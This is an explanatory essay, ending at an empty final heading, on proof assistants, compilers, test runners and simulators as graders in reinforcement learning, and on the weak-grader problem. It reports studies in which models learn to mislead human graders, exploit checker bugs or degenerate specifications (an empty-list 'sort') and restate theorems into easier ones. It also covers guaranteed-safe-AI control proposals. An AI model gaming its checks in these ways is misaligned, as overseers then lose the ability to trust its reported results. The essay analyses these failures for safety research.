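# Proof assistants, compilers and simulators as verifiers whose strength does not depend on model capability

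## Mechanical checkers and the weak-grader problem

A mechanical checker is a program that accepts or rejects an output by fixed rules, without a learned model's judgement. Proof assistants, compilers, test runners and physics simulators are all examples, and mathematicians and engineers relied on them long before language models existed. They matter to AI safety because developers now also use them to grade models during training. A model writes a proof or a program, the checker passes or fails it, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like those that passed. In a survey of training methods, Srivastava and Aggarwal express the hope that no model can trick a compiler or a proof checker. Gupta and Joshi (2026) were less sure after reviewing 58 studies of automatic graders in *Checking the Checkers*.

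### How a grader shapes a model

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model under training, seen as the producer of the outputs that the grader scores. It gets a prompt and makes several attempts, the grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. When the score comes from an automatic check, researchers speak of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). A common algorithm for it, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others on the same prompt:

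advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + a tiny constant)

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a problem and two pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Training makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The formula doesn't include whether an attempt was actually right, so, as Gupta and Joshi note, GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including mistakes.

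Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out the consequences in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Let p be the probability that the grader accepts an attempt, and q the share of accepted attempts that are wrong. Training raises p, but people care about p(1 − q), the probability that an attempt is both accepted and right. This can fall while p rises. For example, if p rises from 50% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 50%, reward rises but p(1 − q) drops from 45% to 40%.

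They also prove that the complete training record (every prompt, attempt, verdict and gradient) would look exactly the same whether all the accepted attempts were right or half of them were wrong, because correctness affects the record only through the grader. No monitor that reads only the record can tell the two situations apart, so someone has to bring in outside information about correctness, for instance by auditing a sample. The proofs assume a fixed grader that never rejects a correct answer and a smoothed-out version of training, though the result about the record depends little on the smoothing.

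### The weak-grader problem

The weak-grader problem is one of many possible causes of accepted errors. A grader less capable than the policy accepts errors it cannot detect, and training then reinforces them. Most graders outside mathematics and code are people or models trained to imitate people's ratings, and both can have this problem.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest measurement of the problem for learned graders. Language models judged solutions to the same set of maths problems, written by different models, without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by the weaker model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. A weak model's mistakes tend to be easy to see, such as self-contradictions, whereas a strong model makes one early mistake and then reasons from it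 consistently, so the judge has little to detect. The experiment involved no training, so it shows that errors get harder to detect but not how fast a policy would learn to produce them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward imitates human ratings, and then had people grade its outputs. Graders had three minutes for a question about a long text and ten for a program. After training, they approved the model's outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. The rate at which they approved wrong answers rose by 24.1 points on the reading task and 18.3 on the programming task. The time limits partly explain the graders' weakness, but training had also made the model better at making its answers look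 right.

In the programming half of the study, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The researchers chose this reward because their pilot graders mostly wrote a few simple tests themselves. The test runner, a mechanical checker, applied its fixed rules correctly, but the model still learned to write partly wrong programs that passed.

Newer tools have not obviously made people better at finding defects in code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes planted a defect. They readily found defects that made a check fail visibly, but when the code passed its checks anyway, they often missed the defect and stayed confident.

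In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated one large reward model's scores as the true scores and trained policies against smaller models that imitated it. As training went on, the true score first rose and then fell, as one would expect from the weak-grader problem. But the gap between the imitation's score and the true score was about the same for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. So a bigger policy does not automatically exploit a grader more, at least at that scale, and the amount of optimization can matter as much as the difference in ability.

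### Four kinds of mechanical checker

Every mechanical checker compares an output with a specification, a formal statement of what the output must satisfy. The four kinds of checker differ considerably in what counts as a specification.

A proof assistant takes a theorem written in a formal language and a proposed proof, and checks each step of the proof against the inference rules of a logic. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from the logic's axioms and the definitions in use, for every case the theorem covers. OpenAI used this check to train an early prover, adding each new proof that the proof assistant Lean accepted to the training data.

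A compiler with a type checker verifies that each operation in the source code receives the types it expects. Types are labels such as "whole number" or "list of whole numbers". A program that passes has no type mismatches, with exceptions that vary by language.

A test runner runs a program on a set of inputs and checks the results, usually against expected outputs. A pass means that the program gave the expected results on those inputs, on that machine, in that run. How strongly a pass suggests that the program will work on other inputs depends on the tests.

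A simulator checks a design or a controller, such as the software that steers a robot's legs. It solves equations for motion and contact in small time steps, then applies a pass criterion, such as whether the robot crossed the room without falling. A pass means that the robot did so in simulation, where the physics only approximates that of a real room.

A checker is sound if everything it accepts meets the stated specification, whoever produced it, and complete if it accepts every output that meets the specification. In training, an unsound checker rewards errors, while an incomplete one withholds reward from correct outputs. Incompleteness is common in checkers that compare a final answer with a reference. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of popular maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

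Soundness is relative to the specification. If the specification is only two tests, a test runner is sound as long as it runs them correctly, which is an easy requirement to meet.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is the proof assistant that most of the recent work on AI provers uses. Here is a small theorem in it, with its proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  exact ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
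```

The top line is the theorem that, for any propositions p and q, a proof h of "p and q" can be used to prove "q and p". The line below it is the proof, which takes the right half of h, then the left half.

Lean does not check this text directly. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, a component called the elaborator first translates it into a much simpler core language. Leaving out some arguments that Lean fills in by itself, the result is:

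```
fun p q h => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

This proof is a function. In this kind of logic, a theorem is a type, and a proof of it is a term (an expression) of that type. The kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that checks each finished proof against the rules of the logic, computes the term's type. Since h has type "p and q", And.right h has type q and And.left h has type p. And.intro takes a proof of one proposition and a proof of another and gives a proof of both, in that order, so the whole body has type "q and p". The theorem requires that type, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the two halves were swapped, the body would have type "p and q" and the kernel would reject the proof. Rocq, an older proof assistant, works the same way, and the Rocq Prover's *Core language* describes its kernel as a type checker too.

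Lean users can generate the term with tactics, small programs that search for proofs, instead of writing it by hand. A language model can write whole files of tactics. Every tactic has to produce a term, and the kernel checks that term the same way however good or bad the search was. Lean's developers point out that bugs in tactics therefore do not threaten soundness.

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the verdict to be right. For Lean it includes the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel, the runtime and the hardware, but not the tactics or the model that wrote the proof. Users can enlarge it by writing proofs that run compiled code to finish a long calculation and accept the result unchecked, which adds Lean's own compiler to the trusted base.

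Both the logic and the kernel's code have to be right. *Don't trust, verify* (Broekhoff, 2025) goes through Mario Carneiro's proof that Lean's type theory is consistent if standard set theory with some additional axioms is. The proof dates from 2019 and does not cover later extensions of Lean. In 2026, Lean's developers fixed a fault in the kernel's code that affected soundness, according to release notes in the Lean Language Reference. Carneiro also showed that no program can decide every typing question in Lean's type theory, so the kernel is designed to accept only part of what the rules allow.

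### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose somebody wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and a policy proposes this:

```
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []
```

A sorting function that ignores its input and returns the empty list will compile, because it satisfies the type "list to list". It also meets the specification that the output is in ascending order for every input, because an empty list has no elements out of order. A correct proof of this exists, and the kernel will accept it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), this function would earn full reward on every attempt, and it is much easier to write than a real sort.

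Requiring the output to also be a permutation of the input (the same items, each as many times as before) excludes this function. It fails on the list containing just 1, because the empty list it returns is not a permutation of that list. The table compares this function with three others.

| Function | Type "list to list" | Test: 3, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3 | "Output is sorted" | "Output is a permutation of the input" |
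|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the empty list | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Returns the input unchanged | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Removes duplicates, then sorts | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Tries every ordering until one is sorted | pass | pass | pass | pass |

A single test catches the function that returns an empty list, which the proof of sortedness accepts, but misses the function that drops duplicates. For lists of numbers, the two proved properties, that the output is sorted and that it is a reordering of the input, allow only one output for each input. The last function, which searches through orderings, satisfies both but is too slow to be useful. Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10^18 orderings, and at a billion orderings a second the search could take 77 years. The specification doesn't limit running time, though whoever asked for the sort presumably wanted it to finish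 reasonably soon.

The specification gap is the difference between what a specification requires and what people wanted. Even a small omission can create a large gap. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), an executable set of decision rules with one rule missing gives the wrong decision in about 10% of 124,416 possible cases.

### Where an accepted error can come from

If a checker accepts an output that nobody wanted, then at least one of three things went wrong. The checker may have accepted an output that fails the specification. The system around the checker may have failed, for instance because the program under test overwrote the file that holds the results. Or the output met the specification, and the specification was wrong. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so:

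P(accepted but not wanted) ≤ P(checker faulty) + P(surrounding system faulty) + P(specification wrong)

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a tool called comparator for proofs whose author may be trying to cheat, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. It then lists what one must still assume about the checker, the surrounding system and the specification. The checker is reliable only if the logic and its implementation in the kernel are sound. The surrounding system includes comparator's own code and the sandbox in which it builds the proof, and both must work correctly. The specification can fail if the theorem statement contains a human error or is presented misleadingly. With a simulator, a bug in the solver counts as a checker fault, while oversimplified physics counts as a wrong specification.

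The inequality bounds the chance that any one attempt produces an unwanted output that the checker accepts. Users see only accepted attempts, so the share of unwanted outputs they see can be higher than the bound. If the three terms add up to 0.1% but only 1% of attempts pass, as many as one accepted output in ten could be unwanted.

The other caution, which bears directly on the weak-grader problem, is that "checker faulty" can mean either that the checker contains a fault somewhere or that this particular output triggers one. Under the first meaning, the policy makes no difference, but the bound is nearly useless because almost all software contains some fault. Under the second, the bound can be very small, but it depends on which outputs the policy tends to produce, and training changes those. If one attempt in a million triggers a fault by accident and is rewarded, training can make such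 outputs common. The probabilities on the right-hand side can therefore change as the policy improves, even though the checker's rules stay fixed.

The inequality does not apply to some tasks. Nobody can write a formal specification for a good eulogy or wise career advice, so a mechanical checker has nothing to compare the output with. This limits the scope of mechanical checking without introducing errors, and a better kernel would not remove the limit.

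## The case that a sound checker escapes the problem

The language-model judge that Zhou and colleagues tested missed more errors when a stronger model had written the solutions. People who trust proof checkers argue that this cannot happen to a sound kernel. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) make this argument in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*. Their AI provers write proofs about cryptographic code, and Lean's kernel checks every proof, "so AI output cannot compromise soundness".

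### A claim about all possible proofs

For a proof assistant, soundness is the following claim:

for every theorem T and every term t, if the kernel accepts t as a proof of T, then T follows from the axioms

The claim covers every term that anyone could write, including terms no current model can find, and it does not mention the policy. For example, if the logic is consistent, there is no proof that 7 is even, so a sound kernel will not accept any term as a proof of it. A more capable policy can search faster and more cleverly, but this only helps it with statements that have proofs.

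A learned judge relies on signs that usually accompany correctness, such as reasoning that never contradicts itself, and a good enough writer can produce those signs in an incorrect argument. The kernel recomputes the type of every part of the term, as it did with the two halves of "q and p", so style has no effect on the result.

In the notation of Moya and colleagues, soundness sets q, the share of accepted attempts that are wrong, to zero. The quantity people care about, p(1 − q), then equals p, so reward cannot rise while correctness falls. They also showed that no one can tell from a training record alone whether the accepted attempts were right. A soundness proof is outside information that can settle the matter, at least relative to the theorem as stated.

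### Ten thousand tries

The difference between a very good grader and a sound one grows with the number of attempts. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts each bad candidate with probability ε, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n bad candidates gets through is

1 − (1 − ε)^n

A grader that catches 999 errors in 1,000 (ε = 0.001) has a 0.99995 chance of accepting at least one of n = 10,000 bad candidates, and on average it accepts ten. With ε = 0, the chance is 0 for any n.

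The independence assumption is unrealistic and can err in either direction. A deterministic grader gives ten thousand copies of the same wrong answer the same verdict, so the extra copies don't raise the chance that it is accepted. Errors can also cluster on particular problems. If the grader accepts every wrong answer on one problem in a thousand and none on the rest, ε is still 0.001 on average, but ten thousand wrong answers to one randomly chosen problem have only a 0.001 chance of getting any accepted.

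Training tends to raise the rate of accepted errors, because it makes outputs like the accepted ones more common. At a constant rate of 0.1%, ten thousand tries would produce about ten accepted errors. If the rate started at 0.1% but doubled after every thousand tries, it would reach 51% in the last thousand, and the total would be about 1,000.

If each of n tries has a chance ε of getting a bad candidate past the checker, the chance that at least one gets through is at most n × ε, whether or not the tries are independent. When ε is 0, that chance stays 0 however many tries there are. But ε is 0 only if the kernel implements sound rules without a mistake, and Lean's developers had to fix a soundness fault in theirs in 2026. Defenders of the view therefore work hard to keep kernels small and to have different people write them.

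### Small checkers, written more than once

The idea goes back to the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who in the late 1960s began work on Automath, an early system for checking mathematics by computer. A proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if it produces complete proofs that a small, independent program can check. The program should be small enough for a sceptic to read, or to write their own version, so that they don't have to trust the large system that found the proof.

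Lean can export a finished proof to a file that other programs read. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, lists this next to the small kernel in his slides, where he also remarks that without the verifier, "an AI said so" is not mathematics. In an interview for Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, he took up the question of whether Lean has bugs. He pointed to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026, which members of the community had put through checkers they built themselves. (Mathematicians still dispute whether that proof answers the original question.)

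The Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark, listed more than a dozen kernels in mid-November 2026, written in languages including C++, Rust, Haskell, C# and the typesetting language TeX. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. If three kernels each had an independent 0.001 probability of accepting a given bad proof, the probability that all three would accept it would be one in a billion.

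That figure is too optimistic, because the kernels all implement the same logic. A flaw in that logic would affect them all, and programmers may well make mistakes at the same difficult points. The kernels' authors may also overlap. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote all the code for one of the kernels, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*. If the same family of models writes the proofs and several of the checkers, their mistakes could be related.

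### Cheap to check, and safe to refuse

A small program can grade a far more capable one because checking a proof is much easier than finding it. If a proof has 100 steps, with ten plausible options at each step, there are 10^100 possible sequences, and a prover needs a great deal of insight to avoid trying most of them. The checker only has to go through the 100 steps it receives. This advantage has limits, since a single step can require the kernel to carry out a very long calculation, but the checker never has to match the prover's ingenuity.

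The kernel's incompleteness matters less than unsoundness would. Suppose a policy makes eight attempts, two of them valid, and the kernel rejects one of the valid proofs. Under GRPO, the accepted proof gets an advantage of about +2.65. The rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the six invalid attempts, so training steers the policy away from a valid kind of proof. If this happens often, the policy ends up less capable than it could have been. But every proof the kernel accepts is still correct, and a theorem may be true even if the kernel rejects a proof of it.

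Some independent kernels rely on this asymmetry. The Rust kernel described in the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* can decline to give a verdict, and it did so on a large proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations that a complete checker should accept. It never rejected a valid proof outright in the same tests.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

The leading example for this view is a proof that no human has fully understood. The Riemann Hypothesis is the 1859 conjecture that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at the negative even integers. The zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the hypothesis. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that he published a four-page note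 and a Lean library of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Alpöge acknowledged that the proof uses methods outside his field that he did not fully understand.

Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* describes how peer review struggled with a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced the proof in 1998, and after four years a panel of twelve referees was "99% sure" of it. Hales then set out to have a computer check the proof, an effort that took until 2014.

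Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions for anyone claiming a Lean proof. He asked whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics) certified that the statement and the proof were correct and that the proof met all four criteria. The two organizations that support this work, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, endorsed the communities' joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprinted in full.

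**The statement.** Alpöge did not write it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already described how they formalized the zeta function and the hypothesis for Mathlib. The American Institute of Mathematics posed the problem with their definition in one line, before any proof existed:

```
theorem riemann_hypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := by sorry
```

The word "sorry" marks a missing proof. Somebody could fill this gap dishonestly by changing what the name RiemannHypothesis refers to, which would be hard to notice in 17 million lines. So the community wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and contains the statement. Two independent tools, comparator and con-leche's compare function, then confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT who published a running log of the checks, compared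 five statements in all. They include a generalization to Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function, but, as Menow's *Claude face à Riemann* points out, not to every kind of L-function.

A library's author could also cheat by assuming the hypothesis as an axiom. Sutherland found only Lean's three standard axioms, which noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists as propext, Classical.choice and Quot.sound. Roughly, propext treats equivalent propositions as equal, Classical.choice lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty type, and Quot.sound makes related elements equal once a proof has grouped them. A leftover "sorry" would have appeared as a fourth axiom.

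Dozens of people compiled the library and got the same export file. A rebuild on a machine without a network connection matched all 61.5 billion bytes of it, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Lean is also a programming language, so source files can run code while they compile. The exported proof is only data, which does not run, so malicious code in the sources could not interfere with the programs that checked it.

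**The checkers.** These are the results that Sutherland and the two communities had reported by 22 November:

| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| nanoda | Full export | Accepted in 27 min 42 s |
| con-leche | Full export | Accepted in 3 min 15 s |
| con-ron | Exported proof | Accepted |
| lean4lean | All 175,187 modules | Accepted, five of them only with a higher step limit |
| Official Lean kernel | Each module separately | Accepted |
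| Official Lean kernel | Full export | Still running in Sutherland's log |

The last row does not quite match the joint statement, which already counted the official kernel among the checkers that had gone through the exported proof. The discrepancy makes little difference to the outcome, because the same kernel had accepted every module and other checkers had accepted the whole export.

Checking the proof also took far less time than producing it. Alpöge and Claude worked on the problem for about six weeks. Nanoda's check took 28 minutes on 80 threads, which is at most about 37 hours of processor time.

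Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. That leaves out the possibilities that the theorem was misstated or that the logic the checkers share is flawed, although the communities looked at both. Sutherland put the chance of a problem at approximately zero. The episode is good evidence that people can settle whether a proof is correct without understanding it, but weaker evidence that the checkers would reject a false theorem, because mathematicians already expected the hypothesis to be true.

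As of early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era" and that any award would have to wait until formal verification is complete. The existing rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

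### Proving the checker sound

Running many kernels does not help if the logic they share is flawed. Con-leche and con-ron address this problem more directly. The joint statement cites a formal proof, "relative to set theory", that neither program will ever accept an invalid proof. Because this theorem covers every possible input, it rules out errors in the rules as well as in the checker's code, which no amount of testing could do.

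"Relative to set theory" means that the guarantee holds if the axioms of set theory do. Some such condition is unavoidable, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Lean's logic can prove that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent, so a soundness proof for all of Lean's logic has to assume something beyond ZFC. Carneiro's proof assumed infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. The joint statement does not specify which axioms the proofs for con-leche and con-ron use. Few mathematicians worry that such axioms are contradictory, and a contradiction in ZFC itself would affect much of mathematics, not only Lean.

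Consistency alone is too weak a guarantee. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) gives the example of ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". If ZFC is consistent, so is this larger theory, yet it proves something false. A checker for it would accept a false theorem even if it never accepted a contradiction.

They show that Lean's logic does not have this defect for a large class of statements. A sentence of second-order arithmetic, which covers whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, is provable in Lean's logic exactly when it is provable in ZFC∞, which is ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. They get from Lean to set theory with Carneiro's construction, which interprets Lean's types as sets. For the other direction, they build a model of set theory inside Lean. Someone who accepts ZFC∞ and sees a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture should therefore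 accept the conjecture. The Riemann Hypothesis has well-known equivalents that concern only whole numbers, so the result also covers any of those that Lean derives from Alpöge's proof.

Even with the soundness proofs, users still have to trust the compiler that builds con-leche, the hardware that runs it, and the checker that verifies its soundness proof, which is written in Lean. Other kernels in the Lean Kernel Arena check con-leche as a test case, but it is unclear whether this includes the soundness proof.

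### From theorems to guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to apply the same argument to controlling AI systems that act in the world. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that even a superintelligent system cannot prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. They propose that powerful AI write both a program and a proof that the program meets a human-approved specification. People could check the proof with a simple program, without understanding or trusting the AI that wrote it. Tegmark and Omohundro also want hardware that runs only code that has a valid proof.

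*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification says which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

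Suppose an AI designs a water tank controller that reads the level once a minute and opens a drain for the next minute if the level is above 7 metres.

- World model: inflow adds between 0 and 2 metres a minute, and an open drain removes 3.
- Specification: the level never exceeds 10 metres.
- Verifier: a program that checks the proof below.

Suppose the level starts at or below 9. If it is at most 7, the drain stays shut and the next reading is at most 9. If it is above 7, the drain opens and the next reading is at most 9 + 2 − 3 = 8. So no reading ever exceeds 9. If the flows are steady between readings, the level changes steadily too, so it stays below 10. This holds for every pattern of inflow in the model, whether a student or a superintelligence designed the controller.

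But if a storm adds 4 metres in a minute, a tank at 7 metres rises to 11 and overflows. The proof is still valid, because the world model excluded such storms. Dalrymple and colleagues recognize that building adequate world models and specifications is a large part of the work, and they expect AI to help with it. People would then have to judge whether the AI's models were accurate enough.

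## The case that mechanical checking moves the problem elsewhere

The safety proof for the water tank was valid, but a storm could still make the tank overflow because the world model left out such storms. Sceptics expect most uses of mechanical checking to have similar gaps, with the weak-grader problem returning in whatever the checker doesn't cover. Some worry about faults in the checker's own code, others about specifications that miss what people wanted, and others about the large amount of work that has no specification.

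### A stronger searcher finds more faults

Soundness covers every possible proof, but only if the kernel is correct. The grader in training is an actual program that depends on other programs. Some experienced users of proof assistants argue that these tools can't yet withstand an author who is trying to fool them. Training rewards a policy for exploiting a bug that an honest user could report.

The proof assistant ACL2 lets users load their own Lisp code once they declare that they take responsibility for it, and such code can make ACL2 accept a proof that 1 + 1 = 3. This is a deliberate feature with sensible uses, but it relies on the good faith of whoever writes the code. Proof assistants also have bugs. At the start of 2026, the public bug tracker of Agda, another proof assistant, listed 83 reports under the label "false", which marks ways to prove a contradiction; 74 of them were closed.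 Every statement follows from a contradiction, so a model that exploited one working bug of this kind could earn full reward on every theorem.

Suppose that on hard problems a policy finds a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts and an exploit once in 1,000. Ten of every eleven rewarded attempts are then exploits. A more capable policy would probably find both more often, so capability alone doesn't determine which is more common. But a false statement has no valid proof if the logic is consistent, so every rewarded attempt on it is an exploit. Training sets that a model has translated from informal mathematics may well contain false statements.

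*The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) answered an early form of this worry by pointing out that a verifier is a single program, so if many people are going to use it, they can put a lot of human effort into checking it. McCarthy also thought the verifier's bugs were unlikely to make it wrongly report that it was correct. That is reasonable for bugs that people run into by accident, but training rewards a policy for finding exactly the unlikely ones.

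His point about effort has held up better. Lean users who answer the objection today say the main weaknesses are in the layers around the kernel, such as code that runs during compilation, and that developers could fix them if they made it a priority. A small kernel has a limited number of faults, and repairs usually reduce that number. The software around it is larger and changes more often, so a capable policy is more likely to find a fault there.

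### Somebody has to judge the statement

Even if the checker and everything around it work perfectly, someone has to decide whether the formal statement is the right one. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made this point in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). The requirements for a program start out informal and the program is formal, so getting from one to the other takes an informal step that no proof covers.

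They also argued that proving that a program meets its specification is valuable only if the two originated independently. In practice, when a program fails, programmers change either the program in light of the specification or the specification in light of the program.

Suppose a payroll rule can be misread in one way, and anyone who formalizes it has a 5% chance of misreading it. If one person writes the program and another independently writes the specification, both will make the mistake only 0.25% of the time. If just one of them makes it, the program and the specification disagree, the proof fails, and someone can investigate. But if the programmer derives the specification from the program, the mistake goes undetected 5% of the time. When a model writes both, the rate is probably closer to 5% than to 0.25%.

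Jones (2026) warns in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* that language models also sometimes rewrite a problem into one that is easier to prove, without showing that the two are equivalent. Developers could ask a second model to compare the formal version with the original, but like any learned grader, that model could become unreliable as the policy becomes more capable.

Most of the 1979 article argues that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading, retelling and reusing its proof, and that nobody would ever do this with the formal verification of a program. It imagines a programmer who feeds in 300 lines of code and gets back 20,000 lines of verification with the message "VERIFIED", which he could only take on faith. Some practitioners welcomed the argument. In *Letter to the Editor*, Pomerantz (1979), a manager of business computing, thanked the journal for explaining why he shouldn't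 look for formal proofs of his company's programs.

*Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) collects several replies. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport did not believe that a general election should decide whether a theorem is correct. W. D. Maurer compared verifiers with compilers, whose machine code nobody reads because people have learned to trust the compiler. But he conceded that a proof of correctness has a formal step, from program to specification, and an informal one, from specification to what users expect, and that neither is valid without the other.

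In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport wrote that the article made some excellent observations. He objected that it compared a reasonable engineering approach with a view of verification that only the most naive proponents held, though he admitted there had been quite a few of them.

Proof assistants have since made the social argument harder to defend. Asperti and colleagues report that by 2009 people had used them to check results such as the four colour theorem (four colours are enough for any flat map), with formal proofs of 30,000 to 75,000 lines. These proofs weaken the argument about specifications much less, because someone still had to make sure that each formal statement meant what it should.

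### From the program to the machine

A proof about a program also does not establish what the computer running it will do. In *Program verification*, Fetzer (1988) distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures that people can prove things about, from programs, which are causal models of those structures. He argued that people can learn what a physical machine does only from experience, so verification could not completely guarantee a program's performance, even in theory.

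Ten researchers protested in a letter to the journal, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989). They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and complained that it cited no one who had promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer replied that Tony Hoare, one of the founders of the field, had in effect promised one. In the passage at issue, quoted in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989), Hoare claims that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be found from its text by pure deduction.

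Barwise, a logician, thought Fetzer's opponents sometimes confused a mathematical model of a computer with the computer. But he saw no special difficulty for programs, because all applied mathematics depends on how well a model fits, and he thought models of computers fit better than average. Fetzer later insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much certainty to claim.

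Thirty years later, Ladkin (2019) offered a quicker refutation in a mailing-list discussion, *Fetzer*. Every program, including those that run on real hardware, meets a specification that is logically equivalent to "true", and the proof takes one step, so program verification can't be impossible. This works against the claim as Ladkin states it, but only by using a specification so weak that meeting it shows nothing useful, so it would do little to reassure people who worry about specifications.

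McCarthy gave the example of an airport control program. One specification could require the program to clear an aircraft for landing only after the previous one has left the runway. This concerns the program's inputs and outputs, so it can be proved from the program's text and the rules of the programming language. Another specification could require the aircraft to land safely. Proving that requires a theory of sensors, radios, pilots and aircraft, which may be wrong. McCarthy suggested writing both kinds of specification and then trying to prove, within such a theory, that meeting the first ensures the second.

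### Work without a specification

Some things people want are much harder to specify than a landing clearance. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal analysis to search for errors in the design of its landing-navigation computer. The analysis could rule out design errors covered by the specified properties, but it could not prove that the rover would land, because that also depended on the weather and on every transistor working.

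Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that its supporters underestimate this limit. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested, for example, that DNA synthesis machines should refuse to operate without a proof of safety. To prove a new virus harmless, a verifier would need a model of what it does in a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The verifier would also need detailed data about real bodies, and users would have to know that their machine matched the one in the proof. A verifier for a chatbot that must not mislead anyone would lack even a definition of "mislead", since a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context.

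In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares one such proposal to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He likes the idea of using AI to build formally verified tools and software, but doesn't think this can replace other work on AI safety.

Supporters answer that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems whose safety is provable. They also expect that AI will get much better at mathematics and that more powerful adversaries will make proofs more necessary. The design argument is partly right. If a DNA synthesizer only makes sequences from an approved list, engineers can prove that it never departs from the list without modeling the human body. But somebody has to decide what goes on the list, and a researcher who needs a new sequence can't use the machine.

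Much ordinary work is even harder to specify. De Millo and colleagues cited an estimate that more than half the code in production systems consists of user interfaces and error messages, which they considered unverifiable by definition. Developers who train models for such work will still need people or learned graders. Mechanical checking could make those graders' job harder if a policy becomes more capable by training on proofs and the same graders then have to judge its reports.

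### A smaller thing to judge

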